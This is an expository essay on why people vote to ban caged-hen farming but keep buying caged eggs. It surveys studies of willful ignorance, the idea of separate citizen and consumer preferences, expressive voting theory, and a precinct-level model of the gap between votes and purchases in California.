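The most direct test, Epperson and Gerster's *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* (2026), combined a laboratory experiment with records of what participants bought for lunch at German university canteens. According to an earlier version of the study, participants could put on a virtual reality headset and watch a film about pigs on intensive farms, or watch a film about the German central bank that they had already seen. They chose between the films at a series of prices, and the researchers carried out one of those choices at random. Someone who preferred to avoid the pig film could therefore end up watching it if the payment was high enough. Afterwards everyone chose a voucher for a canteen meal with or without meat.

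In the earlier version, about 30% of participants avoided the pig film even when it was free. Watching it made people 12 percentage points less likely to choose the meat voucher and, in the canteens, 6 to 9 points less likely to buy meat. After about a week, the canteen effect was indistinguishable from zero.

The people who wanted to avoid the film responded particularly strongly to it, but in the 2026 article their response, too, disappeared within two weeks. The evidence on this group is weaker than the headline result suggests. In the earlier version it was only suggestive in the laboratory and unclear in the canteens, and the pandemic had kept the sample smaller than planned. The canteens also generally offered no higher-welfare meat, so the experiment tested whether students would give up meat for a meal, not whether they would pay more for meat from better-kept pigs.

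Still, a response that lasts a week could help explain the vote-buy gap. Voters have to care about hens on only one day, perhaps at the end of a campaign full of pictures of cages, while shoppers have to care every time they buy eggs.

More pressure on shoppers might not help. In the model of Hestermann and colleagues, a campaign that makes people feel guiltier works on those willing to eat less meat, but the rest deny more because they have more guilt to escape.

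### Chosen ignorance and revealed preference

If a shopper never knew how the hens lived and had no easy way to find out, her purchase shows how she ranks eggs by price, size and taste, but almost nothing about her view of cages. The purchases of someone who chose the blank screen are harder to interpret.

A shopper who chooses not to learn how hens are kept shows a preference for her own peace of mind, not indifference to cages. Sunstein (2025), in *Deliberate Ignorance and Animal Welfare*, argues that people avoid such information because they expect it to make them sad or guilty and to require unwelcome changes in what they do. Neither reason would apply to someone who didn't care about hens, so buying cheap eggs doesn't show that she is indifferent, even though she could have looked.

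Shoppers' preference for not knowing may be weak. In a donation experiment reported in *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*, Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019) found that some people would pay to stay ignorant, but that demand for ignorance fell by about 50% once people received a slightly larger payment for knowing than for not knowing. If shoppers are similar, many purchases made in chosen ignorance depend on how easy it is to avoid the information.

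A shopper's informed choice may not reflect what she really wants. The canteen customers who saw the film of the pigs went back to eating meat, though they presumably still remembered it. Hestermann and colleagues leave the question open because the answer depends on whether a policymaker goes by people's own beliefs or by the true level of animal suffering. In the basic version of their model, people are already doing the best they can given their own beliefs, however they came by them, so the case for intervening on their behalf exists only if the policymaker uses the true level of suffering.

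## The view that people hold separate preferences as citizens and as consumers

Suppose a woman called Ana knows exactly how caged hens live and doesn't pretend otherwise. Every week she buys a dozen caged eggs for $1.77 instead of cage-free eggs for a dollar more, and in November she votes to ban cages. Some philosophers and economists would say she isn't inconsistent, because she was answering different questions when she decided what she wanted for breakfast at those prices and when she voted on how farmers should be allowed to treat hens.

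On this view, a person has both a consumer preference, which ranks products for their own use at given prices, and a citizen preference, which is a judgement about what the community should do or allow. Economists more often assume that each person has one complete and consistent set of preferences. The law article *Consumer preferences citizen preferences* explains that the difference matters because regulators have to settle conflicts between different people, and perhaps also between two choices by the same person.

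### Wants and judgements

The best-known defence of the distinction comes from the philosopher Mark Sagoff, in *The Economy of the Earth*. Applied to Ana, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. When Ana buys eggs, she expresses a want. Wants can be strong or weak, but they aren't true or false.
2. When she votes to ban cages, she expresses a judgement about what is right for the community. She can give reasons for it, and it may be mistaken.
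3. The amount she would pay for cage-free eggs measures a want, so it can't show whether her judgement is correct.
4. Her purchases therefore don't contradict her vote, and they don't show what it is "really" worth.

The third step is aimed at economists who would settle public questions by adding up what people would pay. Sagoff thinks that many environmental questions are more like jury verdicts than purchases, and a jury doesn't reach its verdict by asking how much each juror would pay for a conviction.

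In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, Sagoff describes a meeting in Lewiston, New York, where the federal government had buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project. Parents spoke of their terror when they learned that local children had leukaemia. Officials replied that the fears were groundless and mentioned the risks smokers take. But a parent who smokes can still object to what the government did to her town. Sagoff's own conduct doesn't match his votes. He loves his car and hates the bus, yet he votes for candidates who would tax petrol to pay for public transport. He was glad when a corrupt judge fixed his traffic tickets, but then helped vote the judge out.

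He also tested the distinction by asking his students about a ski resort that Disney wanted to build at Mineral King, a wild valley in California's Sierra Nevada. Few wanted to hike there, and many said they would happily visit the resort, but nearly all thought that building it would be wrong. This was an informal poll in a philosophy class, but the pattern is the same as with eggs.

The argument doesn't explain why Ana's judgement has so little effect in the shop. If caging hens is wrong, paying someone to do it seems at least questionable. Sagoff could answer that Ana judged what we should do collectively, by law, and that this doesn't commit her to paying extra on her own in the meantime. Similarly, people who think taxes should be higher seldom make voluntary payments to the treasury.

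### Moral preferences and commitments

The economist John Harsanyi (1955) distinguished people's "subjective" preferences from their "ethical" ones in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. He called them personal and moral preferences in a later essay, *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour and give extra weight to oneself, family and friends. Moral preferences give everyone's interests equal weight and guide a person's thinking only in the "possibly very rare" moments when she makes herself take an impartial view.

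He also offers a way to work out what one's moral preferences are. Ana should ask which of two societies she would rather live in if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. If *U₁* measures how well the first person's own preferences are satisfied, *U₂* the second person's, and so on for all *n* people, she should choose the society with the higher average:

*W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n.*

Suppose that everyone eats the eggs of one hen and that a ban on cages costs each person $21 a year. If Ana imagines that she could be any Californian, she compares the $21 with how much the average Californian cares about hens, and she might well vote no. If she imagines that she could just as easily be one of the hens, she votes yes as long as leaving the cage is worth more to a hen than $21 is to a person. So impartiality alone doesn't lead to a yes vote. Much depends on whether hens have standing,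 meaning that their interests count in the decision.

Harsanyi thought that people's moral preferences would tend to coincide if they agreed on the facts and on how to compare one individual's gains with another's. But Californians were divided on Proposition 12, with San Francisco strongly in favour and rural Modoc County strongly against. The two places may have disagreed about how much hens suffer in cages. However, support for Proposition 2 was lower where more people worked in agriculture, which suggests that personal interest influenced votes, although farm workers may also know more about hens. Harsanyi thought that a judgement unduly influenced by personal interest isn't a moral judgement. By his standard, votes reflect both moral and personal preferences, so we can't simply treat them as citizen preferences.

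The economist Amartya Sen thought Harsanyi's two rankings were an advance but pointed out that having both doesn't settle what a person should do when they conflict. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen divides concern for others into sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you sick, you feel sympathy, and stopping it would make you better off. If you feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, you have a commitment.

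Ana could have voted yes for either reason. If the thought of cages upsets her, a ban would improve her own life, and an economist can treat her concern like a taste for good coffee. If she votes yes only because she believes cages are wrong, she is acting from what Sen calls commitment, and her vote may do nothing for her own welfare. Sen argues that economists usually assume people choose whatever is best for themselves, which isn't necessarily true when they act from commitment.

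To describe such a person, Sen proposes a ranking of rankings. Ana might have one ranking of eggs by price and taste and a second that puts the hens' welfare first. She shops by the first but may still believe that the second is the better one to have. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post on the essay, gives the example of someone who wishes she liked vegetarian food more, so she may order the vegetarian dish even though she would enjoy the lamb more.

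As that example suggests, a commitment can affect what people buy as well as how they vote. Sen expected the importance of commitment to vary from one field to another, and he thought researchers would need introspection and discussion, as well as observed choices, to establish it. We therefore can't tell from Ana's egg receipts and her ballot whether she has a commitment to hens that she doesn't act on in the shop or a sympathy that is worth less than a dollar a dozen to her.

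### Why a vote might bring out different preferences

The political philosopher Robert Goodin offers an explanation for why people express public-minded preferences when they vote and private ones when they shop. He argues that people have several preference rankings and apply different ones in different settings, and that collective decisions lead them to leave out their more selfish preferences, a process he calls laundering.

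People vote and shop differently partly because some reasons they accept in private are hard to defend in public. Saving a dollar is a good reason to choose a carton of eggs, but an embarrassing one to offer in a debate about cruelty. People also try to live up to their idea of a good citizen. And because a single vote almost never changes the result, a voter has little self-interested reason to vote either way, but can take satisfaction in a moral stand whatever happens.

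Goodin points to village meetings in Thailand, where anthropologists found that people often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would. Values to do with the community had become more important during the discussion. American voters also seem to reward presidents more for a strong national economy than for improvements in their own finances.

The Thai villagers, however, had to argue face to face, while Californians voted on Proposition 12 in private and did not have to defend their choice. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) contrasts theories that treat the secret vote as the decisive political act with theories that deny that politics is private in this way. Goodin's point about public argument fits politics as open discussion much better than it fits a secret ballot, although a campaign gives voters some practice in thinking about public reasons.

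Goodin also thinks governments may sometimes disregard a preference for the sake of the person who has it. If someone wishes she didn't want to smoke but keeps smoking through weakness of will, a government can respect her by counting only the preference she wants to have. This would justify discounting Ana's purchases only if she wishes she bought cage-free eggs. If she is content to buy cheap eggs while the law allows it, she has no higher preference against her own shopping, and anyone who set her purchases aside would be relying on their own judgement rather than hers.

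### How one ranking can produce both acts

Many economists think that this whole apparatus is unnecessary. In Resources' *Environmental economics not dead but thriving*, a reply to Sagoff, the economist Raymond Kopp argues that people's preferences already include preferences about the state of society, some of them ethical. Suppose that Ana ranks three situations, from best to worst:

- all hens are cage-free, and everyone pays extra;
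- most hens are in cages, and Ana buys caged eggs;
- most hens are in cages, and Ana pays extra for cage-free eggs.

In the shop she can't choose the outcome she ranks first, so she buys caged eggs rather than pay extra alone. On the ballot she can choose between a ban and the status quo, so she votes yes, with her ranking unchanged. John and Dan, the two egg eaters, reasoned the same way.

Sagoff would not accept this description of Ana. According to *Price principle and the environment*, a review of one of his later books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that treating moral reasons for protecting nature as benefits to individuals completely misunderstands them. He has a point about language, since economists can make almost any choice look consistent if they can count any moral concern as a preference. But the three-way ranking shows that buying caged eggs and voting to ban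 them is not, on its own, evidence of two separate sets of preferences.

The same complaint applies to the two-preference view. If the only evidence that Ana has a citizen preference against cages is her yes vote, then the preference doesn't explain the vote. Paul and colleagues call the view a "residual hypothesis". Goodin's version is better because it predicts that people will become more public-minded as they discuss a decision together.

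Economists also doubt that citizens' judgements deserve special respect. In *Citizen or Consumer?*, Munger argues for separating how citizens and consumers actually choose from how they would ideally choose. Otherwise, we risk comparing ideal citizens with real shoppers. Real voters on Proposition 2 read an official summary that did not mention the price of eggs, and some may have voted yes without considering cost. Paying a dollar more per dozen might matter little to Ana but a lot to a poor family. Harsanyi's impartial observer has to count that family's loss, so a vote that ignored it would also fail his test.

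Sagoff would reply that good citizens consider costs. The review describes him as favouring political discussion that takes account of economic growth and well-being as well as moral and aesthetic reasons. A yes vote cast without considering prices is a poor judgement by that standard. But the purchase isn't necessarily a better guide, because a shopper can give just as little thought to the hens.

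### Experiments on roles and markets

To test whether people have two sets of preferences, researchers would have to give the same person the same options, with the same consequences, and change only her role. The cookie experiment came close, but a participant's vote could change what her whole group ate, while her purchase affected only her own snack. So someone with the single ranking above could have bought the caged-egg cookie and voted to ban it. A vote in a group of one would be a cleaner test, because banning the cheaper cookie would have the same effect as not buying it. Even then, a participant might vote for the ban to protect herself from temptation.

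The two-preference view also suggests that people would pay more for a ban on caged eggs than for their own carton of cage-free ones, but the Swedish survey by Carlsson and colleagues found no significant difference. Sagoff could object that asking people what they would pay for a law already encourages them to think as consumers. That objection is fair, but it makes his view harder to test with such surveys.

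A separate group of experiments tests whether markets weaken moral concern. Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, let participants in Germany earn money by allowing a mouse to die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, so participants who refused the money saved one. Among people who decided alone, 46% let the mouse die for 10 euros. In the simplest market, a seller responsible for a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split 20 euros, which they received only if the mouse died. In that market, 72% of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less, compared with 76% in a market with several buyers and sellers.

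This is weaker support than it appears for the idea that people have different morals in a market, because the traders went through several rounds while those who decided alone did so once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found that moral concern also declined when people made such choices repeatedly outside a market, and attribute the decline to repetition rather than trade. Repetition could also affect egg purchases. Ana has to resist the cheaper carton every week, but she votes on cages perhaps once in ten years. If repeated choices weaken her concern, her purchases will stop matching her votes even though she has no separate morality for shops.

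Other laboratory markets show that people still care about others when they shop, though less than they do outside a market. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a market in which the cheaper product harmed a third person. Many Swiss participants kept paying extra to avoid the harm, and they responded to prices as if harmlessness were one more attractive feature of the product, which fits a single set of preferences. But participants in both Switzerland and China showed less concern as consumers than people did in a similar choice outside a market. Swiss and Chinese participants were about equally concerned outside the market, yet harmful products were more common in the Chinese market, so the effect of the market setting differed between the two countries.

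These experiments suggest why shopping might make people less public-minded than they are when deciding alone, but they can't show that voting makes people more so, because none of them included a vote. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, studied the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will". Participants did not use it to justify a selfish act that a social norm clearly condemned, but without such a norm they became more selfish when someone else could take their place. Buying caged eggs seems to fit the second case, because the eggs are already on the shelf, another shopper will probably buy them, and, as Caputo and colleagues found, people often think of "conventional" eggs as normal.

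## Expressive voting: when a yes vote costs the voter almost nothing

When Ana buys a carton of eggs, she pays for it and gets that carton, but her vote to ban cages will almost certainly not affect whether the measure passes. Several economists think this is why people vote more generously than they shop. Their explanation doesn't assume that people are ignorant or that they have separate preferences as citizens.

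### The low-cost theory

The economist Gordon Tullock set out the idea in his 1971 essay *The Charity of the Uncharitable*. Tyran and Wagner (2016) retell it in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*. Someone first decides alone whether to give $100 to charity. Then she votes in a group on whether to tax every member $100 and give the money to charity. She might refuse to give on her own but vote for the tax. If she has one chance in a thousand of deciding the result, her yes vote costs her 10 cents on average, and feeling generous may be worth that much to her. If everyone reasons this way, the tax passes and they each lose $100 that none of them would have given on their own.

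Brennan and Buchanan (1984) compared such voters to sports fans, who cheer to show their loyalty and don't expect their cheering to win the game. Brennan and Lomasky (1993), in *The logic of electoral choice*, criticise economists for assuming that people choose in elections just as they do in markets. They open the chapter with Amartya Sen's remark that if people vote simply because they enjoy it, a vote for something needn't mean that the voter prefers it.

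The theory fits in one line. Let *e* be the satisfaction Ana gets from supporting the ban, whatever the result. Let *C* be what the ban would cost her, and *p* the chance that her vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome. She votes yes when

*e > pC.*

Choosing higher welfare adds *pC* to a person's expected costs, where *p* is the probability that her choice decides the outcome and *C* is the extra she pays for higher-welfare products. In a shop *p* is 1, so she pays all of *C*. In a large election *p* is tiny, so even a faint satisfaction from voting yes is enough to outweigh *pC*.

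If *e* lies between *pC* and *C*, Ana votes for a ban that she would reject if the decision were hers alone. John and Dan, unlike Ana, would each impose the ban if they could.

### What a yes vote costs an egg buyer

Suppose Ana eats 300 eggs (25 dozen) a year, and a ban would raise their price by $1.37 a dozen. The ban would cost her about $34 a year. The expected cost of her yes vote is that amount times *p*.

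Economists used to estimate *p* by treating each vote as an independent flip of a weighted coin. If each of the about 12 million Californians who voted on Proposition 12 had independently had exactly a 60% chance of voting yes, the probability of a tie would have more than 100,000 zeros after the decimal point. *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020), a blog post whose author once used this method, says researchers now generally prefer the estimates of Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan.

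The trouble with the coins is that nobody knows their weighting before the vote. Suppose Ana expects 60% to vote yes, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If *f* is the probability density she gives to an even split and *n* is the number of voters, then

*p ≈ f / n.*

Here *f* is about 1.1, so *p* is about one in 11 million. If she had expected a dead heat, *p* would be about one in 1.5 million. Tyran and Wagner cite an average of one in 60 million for the 2008 presidential election.

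*A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) points out that these chances stay above zero even when a recount is possible. With recounts, one more vote slightly changes the odds across a range of close results, instead of deciding the result only when there is an exact tie.

If Ana's vote has a one in 11 million chance of deciding the outcome, voting yes has an expected cost of 0.0003 cents for a year of more expensive eggs, or 0.003 cents for ten years. Satisfaction worth one cent would be more than enough to get her to vote yes, but not to get her to pay $1.37 more for a carton.

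The argument only requires *p* to be well below one, as Brennan and Lomasky stress in *The analytics of decisiveness*, a later chapter of their book. Even a voter who believed she had a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding Proposition 12 would face an expected cost of just 3 cents.

A small *p* also gives voters little reason to find out what a measure would cost them. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) traces this idea, known as rational ignorance, to the economist Anthony Downs. Ana might ignore the price of eggs when she votes either because it barely affects her expected costs or because she never looked it up.

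### Voting for the benefit of others

Ana's vote may also be a sensible attempt to help hens. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) argue that when a voter cares about others, the good her vote might do grows with the number of people affected, and this can make up for the tiny chance of deciding the result. *The expected utility of voting*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, explains that the expected value of such a vote doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, because with ten times as many voters, the chance of deciding the result is about a tenth as large but ten times as many people stand to benefit.

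The same reasoning applies to hens. If the ban would move 40 million of them out of cages, about one for each Californian, and Ana values a year outside a cage at only $1 a hen, then by her estimate the ban does $40 million worth of good a year. A one-in-11-million chance of bringing that about is worth about $3.60 to her, roughly a million times the expected cost of her own eggs.

In the shop, she would have to pay $34 a year to help one hen, a benefit she values at $1. So, like John and Dan, she buys caged eggs but votes yes. A public-minded vote therefore isn't necessarily expressive.

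A careful altruist would also count what other shoppers pay. If Ana gives a stranger's dollar a weight *w* compared with her own, and *γ* is what she would pay to improve one hen's life for a year, her expected gain from voting yes is roughly

*p × 40 million × (γ − 34w).*

The chance *p* affects the size of this gain but not its sign. With *γ* at $1, she should vote yes if she values a stranger's dollar at less than about 3 cents, and no if she values it at more. If the premium doubled, the cutoff would fall to about 1.5 cents. Altruists of this kind would therefore consider the price of eggs when voting, even though their own grocery bills would barely affect their decision.

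The Crooked Timber post points out that people also vote when one side is bound to win. This makes it harder to explain why people go to the polls, but it is less of a problem for explaining yes votes on animal measures. People who voted on Proposition 12 already had a ballot for governor in hand, so even a tiny expected benefit to hens could be reason enough to mark yes.

### Changing the chance of being decisive

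The two accounts can, in principle, be told apart. *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2006) shows that if voting is free, the chance of casting the deciding vote should not change how selfish people vote, or how altruists vote if their aim is to bring about a result. People who get satisfaction from the vote itself should vote more generously as that chance falls.

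A larger group lowers each member's chance of being decisive, but it usually also raises the number of people the result affects. To separate these effects, many experimenters let everyone choose and then carry out the choice of one person picked at random. This lets them set each person's chance of being decisive exactly, but the person picked is fully responsible for the result, unlike any voter in a real election.

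In the first such test, by Carter and Guerette (1992), each participant decided individually, rather than in a group, whether to give part of $2 to charity, knowing that the decision had either a high or a low probability of taking effect. Tyran and Wagner judge that the results gave no clear support to the low-cost theory.

In the 2006 version of their group experiment, Feddersen and colleagues offered a fair option that paid everyone roughly equally and a selfish option that paid nothing to one set of participants and 25% more to the set that included the deciders. Deciders could also abstain, which saved them a small fee. As their chance of being picked to decide the outcome fell, they chose the selfish option less often, but their votes for the fair option did not detectably change. The later published experiment, with 104 participants, also supported the theory, although even then fewer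 than half of those who voted chose the fair option.

Part of this result has little to do with generosity. When a vote costs money and rarely changes the outcome, a selfish person does best to abstain, so selfish votes should fall anyway. Feddersen and colleagues reply that altruists who cared only about the outcome would also abstain, yet votes for the fair option persisted. They calculate that altruism alone could explain the data only if deciders valued some strangers' payoffs as much as their own and other strangers' payoffs four times as much. That is good evidence for an expressive motive in their laboratory. But a Californian who had already gone to vote for governor paid no extra fee to vote on cages, and as of 2006 the researchers had not tested free voting.

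Shayo and Harel (2012) charged no fee. They asked 360 people, in groups of six, how to divide $50. Four members of each group had money at stake, and their chance of deciding the result ranged from 24% down to 0.01%. The share of them choosing an equal split that cost them money was 29% when that chance was highest and 40% when it was lowest, a difference that was only weakly significant. The researchers also included an option that paid the decider no more but left the others worse off, to distinguish generosity from careless answers.

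Between those two conditions, the expected cost of generosity fell by a factor of 2,400, but support for the equal split rose by only 11 points. Most participants either were willing to share even at the higher expected cost or put their own money first even when their vote hardly mattered. If Californians were similar, the low expected cost of a yes vote might explain part of a gap of 33 to 58 points, but probably not all of it.

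Kamenica and Egan Brad (2014) found that the chance of being decisive didn't affect how often people chose to share money. They gave 459 people $5, $10 or $15 each, placed them in groups of nine, and asked whether to share the money equally. Some groups took a majority vote and others used a randomly chosen member's decision. Overall, 49% of choices favoured sharing. Participants' political attitudes had some influence on their choices, but no more when a vote was unlikely to matter.

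### Experiments with real votes

Tyran (2004) came closer to a referendum. He gave 220 people about $10 each and asked them to vote on donating the money to charity. In one version, if enough people approved, everyone had to donate, including those who voted no. In the other, only those who voted yes had to donate. A yes vote was therefore cheap in the first version if the proposal was going to pass anyway, but expensive in the second. Tyran also varied the share of yes votes needed to pass, from 1% to 99%, and asked participants how they expected others to vote.

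People approved more often when they expected others to approve. Under the low-cost theory, they should have approved most often when they were sure their vote wouldn't cost them anything. In *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, Tyran concludes that expressive voting is common but that its cost doesn't explain how people vote. Voting yes seems to feel better when others do it too, which is a kind of bandwagon effect.

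Bischoff and Egbert (2013) held eight referendums on charitable donations with 418 participants. People were more likely to vote for a donation if they thought the charity important, learned that it was popular, or thought their vote unlikely to matter. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2016), in *Expressive Voting and Political Ideology in a Laboratory Democracy*, varied the size of the electorate and found expressive voting among left-wing participants but not right-wing ones. Participants chose between equal incomes and a larger total income, and the two sides had different ideas of which choice was moral. The two sides may also disagree about what is moral in votes on cages, since support for California's measures was higher where more people voted Democratic.

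Tyran and Wagner surveyed nine experiments up to 2016. They count two as clear support for the low-cost theory, three as weak support and four as no support, and call the evidence mixed. The theory may be partly right but hard to confirm through experiments, because many people find probabilities difficult and few think about them when they vote.

People may vote expressively even if the low-cost theory is wrong. Tyran and Wagner cite a study by Morton and colleagues (2015) of French overseas territories, where people could still vote for president after exit polls from the mainland had become public. The news cut turnout by about 11%, but many people voted even though they could no longer affect the result, so they must have had some other reason to vote.

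### When voters can avoid the facts

Ohndorf and Momsen compared purchases and votes more directly in an Innsbruck experiment published in 2022. Their 376 participants repeatedly chose between two options, one of which paid them 50 cents to 2 euros more. The options also differed in how much the experimenters would spend on carbon offsets, which pay for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions elsewhere. Some participants made the choice alone, as a purchase. Others voted in groups of three or eleven, or belonged to groups of three in which one randomly chosen member decided.

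When everyone could see the climate effects, groups of eleven voted less selfishly than groups of three, as the low-cost theory predicts, but only when the selfish option paid up to 1 euro more. At 1.50 or 2 euros more, the difference disappeared.

In other conditions, participants had to click a button to find out which option was better for the climate. Clicking took almost no effort, but some people didn't do it. Choices became more selfish overall, and the difference between large and small groups vanished. People in groups of eleven seemed to avoid the conflict between money and principle by staying ignorant, whereas those with full information had eased it by voting green.

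The results when everyone had full information complicate the explanation of the gap between voting and buying. People buying alone were about as green as those voting in groups of eleven and, when the price difference was small, greener than those voting in groups of three. There was little sign, then, that buying itself makes people selfish. The real-world gap may owe more to differences in the information about cages on ballots and cartons.

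The comparison is imperfect because a vote for the green option also took money from other members of the group, which may have made some people reluctant to impose it. Each condition had fewer than 50 participants, and the participants weren't choosing food. The cookie experiment did involve food, but its group-size result went against the low-cost theory.

### Cheap votes aren't always kind

In the formula, *e* doesn't have to come from kindness. In *Quotation of the Day*, the economics blogger DBx (2019) quotes Brennan and Lomasky's warning that nearly free votes encourage both altruistic and malicious extremes, and that the secret ballot may favour malice. A recent study at Linköping University in Sweden supports the concern about malice. It compared votes with individual decisions in games about other people's advantages, and Nautilus' *Envy at the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that people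 may act more out of envy when they vote. Someone could vote against cages out of dislike for large farming companies, and the ballot would look the same as one cast out of concern for hens.

A small chance of being decisive can also make a selfish vote feel less shameful. *Moral transgressions by groups* (Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser, 2021) studied groups of three who voted on whether to do something immoral. People voted for it more often when it needed more votes to pass, apparently because they could share the guilt. The same effect would make it easier to vote no on a ballot measure to restrict cages, so theory alone can't settle whether a large electorate makes people more likely to vote for hens' welfare.

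### What follows for votes on animals

If the low-cost theory is right, support for a cage ban should hardly depend on how much it raises the price of eggs. Whether the ban costs Ana $34 a year or $340, the expected cost of her yes vote is far below a cent. A family that eats eggs every day should be as willing to vote yes as one that seldom buys them, if both care equally about hens. Altruists who want a good outcome should instead become less supportive as costs to other people rise.

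Real voters seem to notice their own costs when these are large and well publicised. Ghisletta (2023) studied a vote on a Swiss pension reform that imposed a loss on people born in some years but not others. An advertised personal loss of 26,000 francs raised turnout by 5.5 percentage points and rejection of the reform by 22.9 points. Even for a voter with a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, the expected cost of a yes vote would be less than 3 centimes, which should have made no difference.

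Meya, Poutvaara and Schwager (2020), in *Pocketbook Voting, Social Preferences, and Expressive Motives in Referenda*, studied student referendums on buying cheap flat-rate tickets for transport and culture. They used records of how much each student used such services to work out what each would gain. These gains also strongly influenced how students voted, although a significant minority voted out of altruism or to express something.

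Perhaps these voters overestimated their influence. In an experiment by Dittmann and colleagues (2014), the amounts participants would pay for the right to vote suggested that they overestimated theirs. Ghisletta suggests instead that voters get satisfaction from supporting whatever they prefer overall, considering both their own interests and other people's. That explanation fits his results, but it no longer predicts that voters will ignore price. On either explanation, a yes vote on cages looks more like a considered choice than a gesture made without regard to price, at least if the voter knew what the measure would cost. Many voters in 2008 may not have known.

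The other prediction is that some people who vote for a ban they would reject if the choice were theirs alone will regret it when the ban passes and they have to pay. Hillman (2010), in *Expressive behavior in economics and politics*, uses the term "expressive-policy trap" for cases where expressive votes produce policies that people don't want. Tyran and Wagner offer Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union as a possible case, since some people who voted to leave said afterwards that they would have voted differently if they had thought it could happen.

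Regret over a cage ban would be harder to interpret. A voter who sincerely wanted the ban but expected it to add 20 cents to the price of a dozen eggs might also regret her vote when the price rose by $1.37, because she had been misinformed about the price rather than because she had voted expressively. Continued support among people paying the higher price would be clearer evidence against the low-cost theory than regret would be for it.

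## Voting for a rule that binds everyone: free riding and weakness of will

Ana can refuse to pay $34 a year to get one hen out of its cage and still vote for a ban that costs her the same and frees every hen, even if voting gives her no satisfaction. John and Dan made a similar choice with two hens. Vukina and colleagues apply this reasoning to a whole state, and their model predicts the size of the vote-buy gap.

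### A model of the gap

In the model, everyone buys a dozen eggs, either caged at price *p₁* or cage-free at price *p₂*. Each person also has an aversion *λ* (lambda) to caged eggs, which is the amount, in dollars, by which a dozen caged eggs makes her worse off, whoever buys them. Some people have a large *λ*, and some don't care at all. If a dozen eggs is worth *u* to her as food, and *N₁* other people buy caged eggs, her payoff is

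- *u − p₁ − λ(N₁ + 1)* if she buys caged eggs;
- *u − p₂ − λN₁* if she buys cage-free eggs.

She minds the other *N₁* dozens whichever carton she picks, so they make no difference to her choice. She buys cage-free eggs only if her aversion to her own dozen exceeds the premium:

*λ > p₂ − p₁.*

A ban changes everyone's eggs at once. She pays *p₂*, nobody buys caged eggs, and her payoff is *u − p₂*. If she used to buy caged eggs, the ban makes her better off when

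*λ > (p₂ − p₁) / (1 + N₁).*

If Dan is the only other buyer, John's threshold is half the premium, the same condition as before. With a million other buyers and a premium of $1.37, the threshold is just over a ten-thousandth of a cent. Anyone whose aversion lies between the two thresholds buys caged eggs and votes to ban them.

The size of this group depends on how aversion varies. Vukina and colleagues assume that a share *r* of people have no aversion at all, and that the aversions of the rest range evenly from zero up to some maximum, *h*. The gap is then

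*(1 − r) × (p₂ − p₁)/h × N₁/(1 + N₁).*

In a large electorate the last factor is practically 1, which leaves

*gap ≈ (1 − r)(p₂ − p₁) / h.*

In the average Californian precinct in 2018, 62% voted for Proposition 12, 15% of the eggs sold were cage-free, and the premium was $1.37 a dozen. Because the voting threshold is so close to zero, everyone who cares at all votes yes, so *r* is 0.38. The cage-free buyers are the people whose aversion exceeds $1.37:

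*0.62 × (1 − 1.37/h) = 0.15,*

which makes *h* about $1.81. The gap is 0.62 × 1.37/1.81, or 47 points.

Those values have to give the right gap, because they come from the two shares that define it. But they also come close to the results of Lusk's survey of egg buyers. With them, 62% of shoppers would choose cage-free eggs at the same price as caged ones, 45% at 50 cents more and 28% at a dollar more. Lusk projected 64%, 45% and 33%. The model's median shopper would pay 35 cents extra, compared with 30 cents in his survey. This is encouraging, but his survey was national and asked about hypothetical purchases, and many respondents liked cage-free eggs for reasons other than the hens' welfare. Woolley estimates from store sales that the median shopper would pay only 11 cents extra.

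### Who cares, but not how much

In this model, the vote reveals *r* and only purchases reveal *h*, so a vote like this shows how many people care at all but not how much they care. If everyone's aversion fell to a hundredth of its current level, the most concerned person in California would pay less than 2 cents extra for a dozen cage-free eggs. Nobody would buy them at a premium of $1.37, but the yes vote would still be 62%.

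That matters for judging whether a ban does more good than harm. Suppose that, after paying for their eggs, 62 out of 100 people each come out $1 a year ahead and the other 38 each lose $34. The ban passes easily, although the gains total $62 and the losses $1,292, not counting any benefit to the hens.

In *Media Advertising and Ballot Initiatives*, Richards, Allender and colleagues (2011) had already used the price people would pay for eggs as a stand-in for their votes. They sold real cage-free eggs in an experiment and assumed that a vote depended only on whether someone would pay more for them than for conventional eggs, not on how much more. They also showed participants advertisements from the Proposition 2 campaign. The advertisements in favour raised the prices people would pay by more than the advertisements against lowered them, and also made the prices more similar.

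According to the model of Vukina and colleagues, the gap should widen if average aversion rises while its spread stays the same, or if the spread shrinks while the average stays the same, because more people then care somewhat but not enough to pay the premium. A campaign can therefore win more votes for hens than it wins cage-free customers. The gap narrows if fewer people care at all, because votes then fall by more than cage-free sales, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the public is callous.

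### The test in California's precincts

Vukina and colleagues tested their model on 18,837 Californian precincts. For each precinct, they subtracted the cage-free share of egg sales at nearby stores from the yes vote on Proposition 12, then looked at which local characteristics went with a larger gap. Because *r* and *h* can't be observed directly, they used registration with right-leaning parties as a proxy for *r*, and inequality in income or a measure of education as a proxy for *h*.

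Precincts with a higher premium had larger gaps, as the model predicts. But people buy less of almost anything when its price goes up, and lower cage-free sales automatically widen the gap, so the same result would appear if voters were expressive or if people had separate preferences as citizens and consumers. The effect was also small, since a typical difference in the premium between precincts (one standard deviation) changed the median gap by about 1 point.

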